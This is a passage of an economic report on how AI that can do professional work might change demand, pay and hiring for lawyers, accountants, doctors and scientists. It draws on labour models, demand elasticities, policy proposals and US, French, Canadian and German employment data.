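Professional customers can still influence what gets built, because they can afford high prices and sign long contracts. By September 2026 Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. Much of its growth comes from customers using AI for software and office work, and the total doesn't show how much lawyers or accountants contribute. Lenders would have better evidence of demand if professional firms renewed their contracts at full price after a year or two and bought more. A large accounting firm that signed a five-year contract in 2027 would give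 a cloud company a reason to order chips for 2030, whereas one that waited until 2030 would have to compete for the capacity that already existed.

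## How AI professionals would change demand for human ones

An accounting firm that adopts AI could end up with fewer accountants, the same number or more, depending on which tasks AI takes over, how far fees fall, and how much more work clients buy at the lower price.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In the best-known model, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, describes how this affects demand for workers. If AI takes over testing invoices, accountants lose that work. But audits become cheaper, so clients may buy more of them, which raises demand for the tasks accountants still do. AI may also create new tasks, such as writing the rubrics developers use to train models.

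Workers do worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces, a case economists call "so-so automation". If AI did $150,000 worth of accounting for $140,000, accountants would lose the work, but fees would fall too little to bring in many new clients.

Economists disagree about how much new tasks will help workers. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less hopeful, arguing that new jobs only recombine old elements. Writing prompts for AI, for example, consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If AI can already do each element, it may be able to do the new job as soon as the job appears.

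### How much more work clients would buy

Suppose AI removes 60 per cent of the human hours in a legal case, and the price falls by 60 per cent as well. The effect on lawyers then depends on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, then compared with before:

number of cases = 0.4^(−e)

total human hours = 0.4 × number of cases = 0.4^(1−e)

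Each case takes 40 per cent of the hours it used to. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients bring 1.58 times as many cases, so total hours fall to 63 per cent of their former level. With an elasticity of 1, they bring 2.5 times as many cases and total hours do not change. With an elasticity of 1.5, they bring almost four times as many, and total hours rise to 158 per cent of their former level.

Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines increased coal use. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox helps workers only if demand responds strongly to price and AI is a poor substitute for people in the remaining tasks.

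Most estimates of the price elasticity of demand for professional services are well below 1. The strongest evidence is a randomised American experiment in which Manning, Newhouse and colleagues compared people whose health insurance left them paying different shares of the bill. *Impacts of cost-sharing rate increment on the expenditure of outpatient care* (2026) measured how older people in Japan reacted when their share rose. *Empirical Models of Demand for Out-Patient Physician Services* reviews 46 publications. The evidence for law is much more limited. Rutgers University's *Estimated Price Elasticities of Demand for Various Goods and Services*, a table for students, gives a short-run figure for legal services.

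| Service | Demand elasticity | Total human hours left in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor visits by older people in Japan | 0.14 to 0.18 | 45 to 47% |
| Medical care in the American experiment | 0.2 | 48% |
| Legal services, short run | 0.4 | 58% |
| Outpatient doctor visits, most usual result | Below 0.5 | Below 63% |
| Physician services, Rutgers table | 0.6 | 69% |

In the American experiment, people whose insurance covered only very large bills spent 31 per cent less than people who got free care. Free care therefore raised spending by about 45 per cent. But the number of treatments in the example would have to rise by 150 per cent to keep doctors' total hours unchanged.

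There are few estimates for accounting, but demand for audits probably responds little to price, because a listed company needs only one a year however cheap they become. In science, by contrast, a funder that always spends its whole budget will pay for 2.5 times as many studies if each costs 60 per cent less, an elasticity of exactly 1.

These figures may understate how much demand would grow over a decade, because they mostly measure how people react to modest changes in the price of an existing service. A visit to a doctor also takes time, whereas a patient can consult an AI from home at any hour. Some studies of developing countries found elasticities above 1. In law, Terms.Law's *AI & The Future Demand for Legal Services* cites a 2022 estimate by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for Americans on low incomes, that these people get inadequate help or none with 92 per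 cent of their substantial civil legal problems. Each new lawsuit also creates work for the other side's lawyer.

Demand for health care also grows as people become richer, so doctors' hours could rise even if cheaper visits did little to increase demand. But based on the measured elasticities alone, cutting the hours per patient by 60 per cent would leave much less work for doctors. The outcome for lawyers is harder to predict because many poorer people with legal problems now lack proper help.

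### Why fees may not fall as much as costs

The example assumes that clients get the whole saving. If AI removes 60 per cent of the human hours from each job but the fee falls by only 30 per cent, total human hours drop to 68 per cent of the old level, even with an elasticity of 1.5. Demand would need an elasticity of about 2.6 to keep total hours from falling.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, explain why AI could let the most expensive law firms raise their fees. AI makes cheaper firms better at routine work, so clients who care most about price move that work to them. The clients who stay want a trusted name for an important case and are less likely to leave over a higher fee. Some may also forbid their lawyers to use AI on such cases.

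The largest American law firms' revenue rose by 13 per cent in 2025, although their billable hours hardly changed, and demand grew faster at lower-priced firms. These figures fit the theory but are weak evidence that AI caused the changes, because clients had begun moving work to cheaper firms before generative AI. A firm's average rate also rises when it loses lower-priced work, even if its prices stay the same. For example, a firm that sells 100 hours at $1,000 and 100 at $600 averages $800 an hour. If it loses half of the $600 hours, its average rises to $867.

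### Whether AI takes the simple or the difficult tasks

Computers took over much of the routine work of two clerical jobs in the United States between 1980 and 2018, with opposite results. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent and their number fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent and their number rose by 175 per cent.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute the difference to the tasks that remained. Accounting clerks lost filing and simple arithmetic and kept the harder problems, which fewer people were qualified to solve. Inventory clerks lost the calculations and kept counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do. The same pattern held across 303 occupations, with wages rising by 18 per cent where the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation.

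AI that drafts standard contracts can help a law partner by taking over a chore, but harm a trainee by replacing their main skill. AI that diagnoses well could let nurse practitioners do work that now requires a doctor, which would raise nurse practitioners' pay and lower doctors' pay.

This theory may not apply to the professions, because Autor and Thompson assume that demand for an occupation's output has an elasticity above 1. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because clients did not want much more bookkeeping, rather than because too few people qualified. If the low elasticity estimates for medicine and law are right, AI could reduce the number of doctors and lawyers in the same way, and those who remained could not count on higher pay.

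### What happens when one step stays human

A step that only a person can do may become more valuable as the other steps get cheaper. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 an hour and a case takes 16 hours of drafting and four hours in court, so the client pays $4,000. The lower estimate of computing costs in the previous section, $56,160 for a year of AI work, comes to about $28 an hour, so AI could do the drafting for about $450. A client still willing to pay $4,000 would have $3,550 left for the four hours in court, or nearly $890 an hour.

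Few lawyers would earn that much. If AI did the drafting, each lawyer could appear in five times as many cases, and competition for court work would lower the rate unless the number of cases also grew about fivefold. If AI could later handle the hearing too, and courts allowed it, a client with no preference between AI and a human lawyer would pay the human no more than about $28 an hour.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy in which AI can do every kind of work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or perhaps judging. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too, so firms eventually automate all of it. They may leave some supplementary work to people. In either case, a person's pay cannot exceed the cost of having computers do the same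 work.

How suddenly pay changes depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate one task at a time and workers have time to move to other work. If the limit is AI's ability, firms can automate a task as soon as a model learns to do it, and pay can drop abruptly when the last task in a job is automated. Using AI for a tenth of the four professions' work would take only a small share of the world's AI chips, so the second case looks more relevant to them. Licensing and slow reorganisation could still soften the drop in pay.

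Korinek and Suh simulate four paths for AI automation. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can rise indefinitely. If AI can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times as fast as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. The fourth path is the closest to professional-level AI by 2030. In it, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, perhaps most office work, and then progress gets harder. Wages fall sharply, then recover once investment in machines has caught up and human labour is scarce again.

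The models differ mainly in what they assume:

| Model | Important assumptions | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | People who lose tasks move straight to other work | Rises if cheaper output and new tasks outweigh the lost ones |
| Autor and Thompson | Each worker must be able to do all of a job's remaining tasks | Rises if AI takes the simple tasks, falls if it takes the difficult ones |
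| Korinek and Suh | The basic tasks never change, and people save to build more machines | Rises at first, then collapses if AI can do everything |
| Restrepo | Computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources | Total wages don't end up lower, but become a tiny share of income |

Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. But they would need land, energy and buildings, and an AI economy could outbid them for all three. Restrepo admits that his proof fails if such resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help expand their supply. Korinek and Suh find that scarce resources could make the fall in wages worse. Even if Restrepo is right about total wages, lawyers could still lose while other workers gained.

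### Who would train the people who check AI

Trainees learn a profession by doing the routine work that AI is likely to take first. An audit partner who notices errors in a file that looks correct has usually spent years testing invoices and asking clients difficult questions. Dominski and colleagues note that, for this reason, several theories of expertise predict losses for less experienced workers first.

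Trainees also help to pay for their own training. Suppose a trainee costs an accounting firm $120,000 a year in pay and supervision, and clients pay $130,000 for her work. If AI can do the same work for $71,160, the lower estimate with human checking, the trainee costs the firm about $49,000 a year more than the AI. The firm might accept this to gain a good partner later, but she can leave for a competitor once trained, so each firm would prefer to let others do the training.

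The shortage would take years to appear. In a hypothetical profession with 300,000 senior members, who each work for 30 years after eight years of training, about 10,000 retire each year. If firms halve their intake of trainees in 2027, they save money at once, but the number of seniors does not change until 2035. It then falls by 5,000 a year, to 250,000 by 2045, and firms cannot quickly reverse the decline because new trainees need eight years to become seniors.

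Firms that take on fewer trainees now are betting that AI will be able to check its own work reliably by 2035. If it can, they will have lost little. Otherwise, the number of experienced professionals will limit how much of AI's work can be checked, and clients and the public will suffer along with the firms.

Autor and Thompson think the problem can be solved, because medical residencies, legal clerkships, apprenticeships and flight simulators already let beginners practise under supervision. The simulated companies that developers build to train AI accountants could also train human ones. Autor and Thompson also cite some evidence that AI itself can speed up learning: in one study, customer service agents with an AI assistant became proficient sooner. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that in some experiments beginners may have done better only because they pasted in the AI's answers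 unchanged. Trainees who work that way don't learn to recognise a bad memo, even if the ones they hand in are good.

### Who would gain

By a rough calculation, a tenth of the four professions' work in the United States is worth about $78 billion a year, at $150,000 for each working year. If AI did that work at the lower of the earlier cost estimates, AI companies would receive $29 billion and the people who checked it about $8 billion, leaving $41 billion in savings for clients and the owners of firms to divide. On the higher estimate, AI would cost more than people, so there would be no savings.

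The $41 billion would go mostly to clients where they can compare prices, as in bookkeeping, while firm owners would keep more of it where clients pay for a reputation. AI companies' share depends on how hard they compete. In the long run that Restrepo describes, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power, but AI would by then be doing far more than a tenth of the work in four professions. Professionals whose hours AI replaced would lose income unless they found other work.

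People who cannot afford a professional today could gain the most relative to what they have. Zhang and colleagues model someone who can hire a lawyer, represent herself or drop her claim. Suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 80 per cent of the time. If she represents herself, she wins 50 per cent of the time and preparing the papers takes effort she values at $3,000. She does best to represent herself if the claim is worth between $6,000 and $10,000. If AI cuts the value of that effort to $600, the range becomes $1,200 to $18,000. She then pursues claims between $1,200 and $6,000 that she would have dropped, and no longer hires a lawyer for claims between $10,000 and $18,000.

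A change of this kind has occurred in American federal courts. In nearly two decades up to 2023, people representing themselves were involved in 9.5 to 12.1 per cent of civil cases not brought by prisoners, but in the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that makes AI tests, found large increases in several types of case that need a lot of drafting, such as civil rights. There was no rise in California's small claims courts, where the paperwork is a one-page form.

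Between 2022 and 2025, self-represented cases grew by 86 per cent while cases with lawyers on both sides grew by 21 per cent, which suggests that many of the extra self-represented cases were new rather than taken from lawyers. However, cases with lawyers were still 3 per cent below their 2019 level. The timing fits the spread of chatbots but does not prove that they caused the rise in self-represented cases. The figures also don't show how many of these people won, and courts have caught hundreds of people citing cases that AI invented.

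### Policy answers

Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected labour-force participation to fall only modestly by then, even if AI progressed rapidly. Governments are therefore more likely to face groups of people whose skills have lost value than an economy without jobs.

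**Wage insurance** covers part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. An American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade covered half, within limits. People eligible for it found work about three months sooner and earned roughly $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. The programme paid for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. This is the best-tested of the proposals, but it depends on other jobs being available, and it doesn't help graduates who can't find a first job.

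**Paying for training** would address that gap. A government could subsidise supervised posts in law and accounting so that firms no longer lose money by taking trainees. But the government might then be paying people to spend eight years learning work that AI ends up doing better.

A **universal basic income** would give everyone regular tax-funded payments and could reach people quickly. Autor and Thompson object that it would leave ownership concentrated and depend on continuing political support. They prefer **universal basic capital**, which would give each person a stake in productive assets from birth. That would protect people if their labour lost value, but spreading ownership widely would take decades, and poorer people might sell their stakes early. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns.

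**A token tax** would charge for the use of AI and could finance any of these programmes. Critics say it would raise prices and prevent the growth in demand that might keep professionals employed. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) replies that governments could delay the tax until AI was transforming economic growth. The delay would keep services cheap until then, but the tax would raise no money for the first people who lost work. Firms might avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own computers.

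**Reserving work for people** by law would keep human labour scarce. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains if AI were about to match them at everything, but it would mean giving up a growing share of output. Many voters might accept that loss to keep human judges. If routine legal advice or simple prescriptions were reserved, much of the loss would fall on people who can't afford a professional now, while the professions that asked for the protection would benefit.

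## What employment data show so far

If AI takes over routine work first, beginners should lose work before their senior colleagues do. American payroll records fit this prediction. Studies from other countries give mixed results, and no research so far proves that AI has caused a general loss of professional jobs.

### American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each task, and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

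Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers they had at the start, the exposed occupations now have 890, compared with the 1,100 they would have if they had grown as fast as the others. This 19 per cent shortfall is the study's headline figure.

The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Young people were no more likely than before to leave or lose an exposed job, so the gap comes from hiring. Basic pay has changed little by comparison, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. How people use AI also seems to matter, since employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Anthropic's Claude and showed no such pattern where people mostly use it as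 a helper.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halved, from 18 to 9 percentage points. This drop is hard to interpret because the adjustment may remove the effect of something unrelated to AI, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

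A large Census Bureau survey raises a more serious doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind those in the least exposed in the ADP records, but only about 2 points behind in the survey, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, 23 points in one and 21 in the other. In education, health and public administration they show gaps in opposite directions, although a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of this. The gap therefore looks real in the part of the economy that includes law and accounting firms, but not necessarily in hospitals and universities.

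### Evidence from job totals and other countries

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to set up, and the Burning Glass Institute. The researchers calculate that the United States would now have 33.4 million white-collar jobs if their number had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. It has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. The researchers attribute this to employers not hiring workers, rather than to layoffs.

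The shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. If trend growth after 2019 were about two-thirds of a percentage point lower each year, there would be no shortfall. White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. These figures don't depend on an assumed trend, but the fall followed heavy hiring in the pandemic and a rise in interest rates, and the researchers accept that both may have contributed.

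In France, Bertheau and four others found a sharp drop in permanent hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, but no wave of layoffs. Bertheau (2026) describes their study for the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris in *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring or increased job losses, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young Canadians fell more in the jobs that AI is least likely to affect.

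| Source | What it measures | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment, ages 22 to 25 | −11% | +10% |
| France, Bertheau | Permanent hires, ages 21 to 29 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Canada, HeadTopics | Hiring rate, ages 15 to 29 | From 3.2% to 3% | From 4% to 3.3% |

European evidence is divided too. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen 14 per cent since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in the most exposed occupations rose 1.8 per cent. But Eurofound, an EU agency, examined all 27 member states and could not confirm that AI had hurt young people more than others.

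### Why the studies disagree

Some of the studies count people in jobs and others count new hires, and the number of people in jobs changes more slowly. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers. Each year a quarter of them leave or become too old for the group, and employers hire 250 replacements. If hiring drops by 30 per cent, to 175 a year, and stays there, the number of young workers falls to 925 after one year, 869 after two, 827 after three and 795 after four, and eventually settles at 700.

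In this example the shortfall passes 19 per cent between the third and fourth years, at about the same point as the American gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the gap has widened steadily, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. A single early drop in hiring would produce a similar pattern, so the widening doesn't prove that AI's effect is growing.

The studies also cover different age groups, and Statistics Canada's includes teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 per cent by mid-2026. A bad market for teenagers lowers hiring in less exposed jobs, which could hide a fall in the hiring of graduates for more exposed ones. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people have had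 growing difficulty finding work in highly exposed occupations, while people already in those occupations leave or lose their jobs about as often as others.

Researchers also define exposure differently. The ifo Institute measured what AI could do in each occupation, and Eurofound measured how much workers actually use it. An occupation can rank high on the first measure and low on the second if its employers have been slow to adopt AI. Eurofound found that hiring slowed by similar proportions for young and older workers in the occupations that use AI most.

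Interest rates are the best-known rival explanation. Economists at Google blamed them when the first version of the American study appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Higher rates make firms cautious about hiring, and American rates began to rise only months before ChatGPT's release. However, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the 18-point difference unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates started to fall. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

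Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more of the decline. By mid-2020, employment of young Americans in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. In Canada, the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding was above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, but had fallen to 2.5 per cent by 2022 and 1.9 per cent by 2026.

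Remote work may also make firms less willing to hire beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. One group of researchers found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result with the ADP records.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young Americans in some office occupations. AI's share of the 19 per cent gap is unknown, and could easily be half or less.

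### How to separate AI from other causes

Researchers need to link each firm's use of AI to its hiring, which the ADP records don't allow because the firms are anonymous. Even with that link, simply comparing firms with and without AI can mislead. Growing firms may adopt AI sooner, and firms without it may cut hiring because they expect to buy it or are losing customers to competitors that have it.

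A staggered introduction of AI would provide more convincing evidence. A large accounting firm could give AI to a randomly chosen half of its offices a year before the rest. If those offices then hired fewer trainees than the rest, interest rates and remote work could not explain the difference, because they affect both halves equally. Figures on output would also help, because an office that completes as many tax returns as before with fewer juniors has become more productive, while a drop in returns may simply mean it has lost clients.

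Companies' own explanations for redundancies are much weaker evidence. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, notes that firms sometimes blame AI for job cuts they made for other reasons. It concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

### Hiring in the four professions

The 19 per cent gap provides very little evidence about doctors and lawyers, because few Americans qualify in either profession by 25. Both require several years of study after a first degree. Accountants, paralegals and laboratory assistants can start at 22, so a fall in hiring would appear sooner in those jobs.

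The exposure rating for law also looks out of date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the jobs that people can do from home but that have relatively low exposure to AI, yet models now meet more than 90 per cent of the criteria on Harvey's legal assignments. Bookkeeping and auditing clerks rank relatively high, which is consistent with the tests on classifying transactions.

In medicine, the clearest evidence still comes from radiology, where training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025 and pay had risen sharply. The number of lawyers' jobs was still growing slowly, from 859,000 in 2023 to 864,800 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This total could hide a fall in recruitment of new graduates, who make up a small share of the profession because lawyers work for decades.

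The professional services results are the most relevant to accountants, but they combine accounting with law, consulting and many other fields. Evidence on scientists is even weaker, because many work in universities, hospitals and government, where the payroll records and the Census Bureau's survey conflict. Research posts also depend on grants, so a change in public funding could alter hiring more than AI does.

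Pay data show no clear warning signs in any of these fields. Across all occupations, starting salaries for young recruits have no obvious relationship with AI exposure. This may be because employers are slow to change salaries, or because AI is taking over both simple and difficult tasks, which would push pay in opposite directions.

### What German tax firms planned

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) tested whether employers change their plans when they learn how much of their staff's work a machine could do. They invited every licensed tax adviser in Germany to take part in the experiment between November 2024 and April 2025. Participants first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations computers could already do. The researchers then showed randomly chosen participants some or all of the estimates from the Federal Employment Agency's research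 institute. A control group saw only its own answers.

| Occupation | Share of core tasks that computers could do |
|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% |
| Tax adviser | 62% |
| Auditor | 57% |

Most advisers' initial estimates were too low. Those who saw the official figures raised their estimates, especially for clerks and assistants. They also expected higher revenue and profits, but planned almost no extra pay for their staff and did not change their hiring plans. Brüll and colleagues found no change in job advertisements either. The advisers became more interested in adopting AI and training their employees, and expected new work in areas such as legal technology and compliance.

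This is probably because fees for tax advice in Germany are largely fixed and staff have been scarce for years. A firm whose clerks work faster can't cut its prices to attract clients, but it can accept clients it would otherwise have turned away. Owners then keep most of the gain. An American firm that competes on price and can easily find staff might respond differently.

The official percentages are also imprecise. They count every core task equally, however long it takes, and cover all software, including accounting programs that firms have had for years. An owner who reads that computers could do all of a clerk's work, but still needs three clerks, may reasonably conclude that the figure has little to do with hiring. Firms that already used AI regularly reacted differently, planning both fewer dismissals and fewer hires than before. The American and French studies found the same combination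 of few layoffs and few openings.

Other employers expect some job losses. In an article for the Banque de France, Genre and Parpais report that French firms surveyed in early 2026, about 7,000 in all, expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects most of these professions to keep growing. According to *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025), the Bureau starts from historical data, which already reflect the effects of earlier technologies. It adjusts an occupation's projection for a new technology only when its research gives a clear idea of the effect on jobs. Otherwise it assumes that technology will change work at about the same pace as in the past, and its methods are not designed to capture extremely rapid change.

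| Occupation | Period | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 2025–35 | 862,800 | 894,100 | +4% |
| Lawyers | 2023–33 | 859,000 | 903,300 | +5.2% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 2023–33 | 366,200 | 370,500 | +1.2% |
| All occupations | 2023–33 | 167.8 million | 174.6 million | +4% |

The Bureau expected AI to affect paralegals more than lawyers. It reasoned that lawyers must still check a model's output for errors, that clients prefer advice from a person, and that lower costs would support demand. Its growth projections for 2024–34 were a little lower for both, at about 4 per cent for lawyers and close to zero for paralegals. It projected growth of about 5 per cent for accountants and auditors and 9 per cent for medical scientists.

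Two past cases show how this caution can succeed or fail. In the 2010s the Bureau chose not to lower its projection for truck drivers to account for self-driving vehicles, and the number of drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. The Bureau correctly expected digital cameras to replace film, but it underestimated how quickly workers who developed photographs would lose their jobs. It projected that their employment would fall by 23.6 per cent between 2004 and 2014, and it fell by 67 per cent, from 86,300 to 28,800.

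The legal projection could be off by just as much if AI improves as the confident forecasters expect. Suppose that by 2033 AI does a tenth of lawyers' work (the threshold for deployment at scale), checking it takes 1 per cent of their hours, and lower prices bring in no new cases. The profession would then need about 822,000 lawyers instead of the projected 903,300. That would be 4 per cent fewer than in 2023, whereas the projection shows growth.

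If AI cut the human hours in every case by 60 per cent and fees fell by the same percentage, the United States would need about 521,000 lawyers in 2033 at the short-run demand elasticity of 0.4, or 1.43 million at an elasticity of 1.5. Both figures assume that all firms fully adopt AI within the decade, and the employment data so far show no sign of that.

### From today's data to 2030

The number of people in each profession will probably change little by 2030, whatever AI can do. The Bureau expects about 22,100 openings a year for doctors, of which about 19,000 replace people who leave. If no new doctor started work in 2028, 2029 or 2030, the profession would shrink by about 57,000, or less than 7 per cent. A larger fall would require hospitals to dismiss doctors. Stable totals are therefore weak evidence that AI can't do the work.

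Hiring of beginners reacts faster, but it can't support a precise forecast either. If the American gap keeps widening at the past year's pace, it will reach almost 39 per cent by the end of 2030. If it came from a single 30 per cent drop in hiring, as in the example, it will level off and reach only about 27 per cent by then. The figures up to June 2026 fit both accounts. They also predate the models that now score highest on tests of professional work, so they mostly reflect how employers reacted to weaker models.

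Employment figures are also a poor measure of deployment, since firms can cut trainee posts before they use AI, or use it heavily without cutting any.
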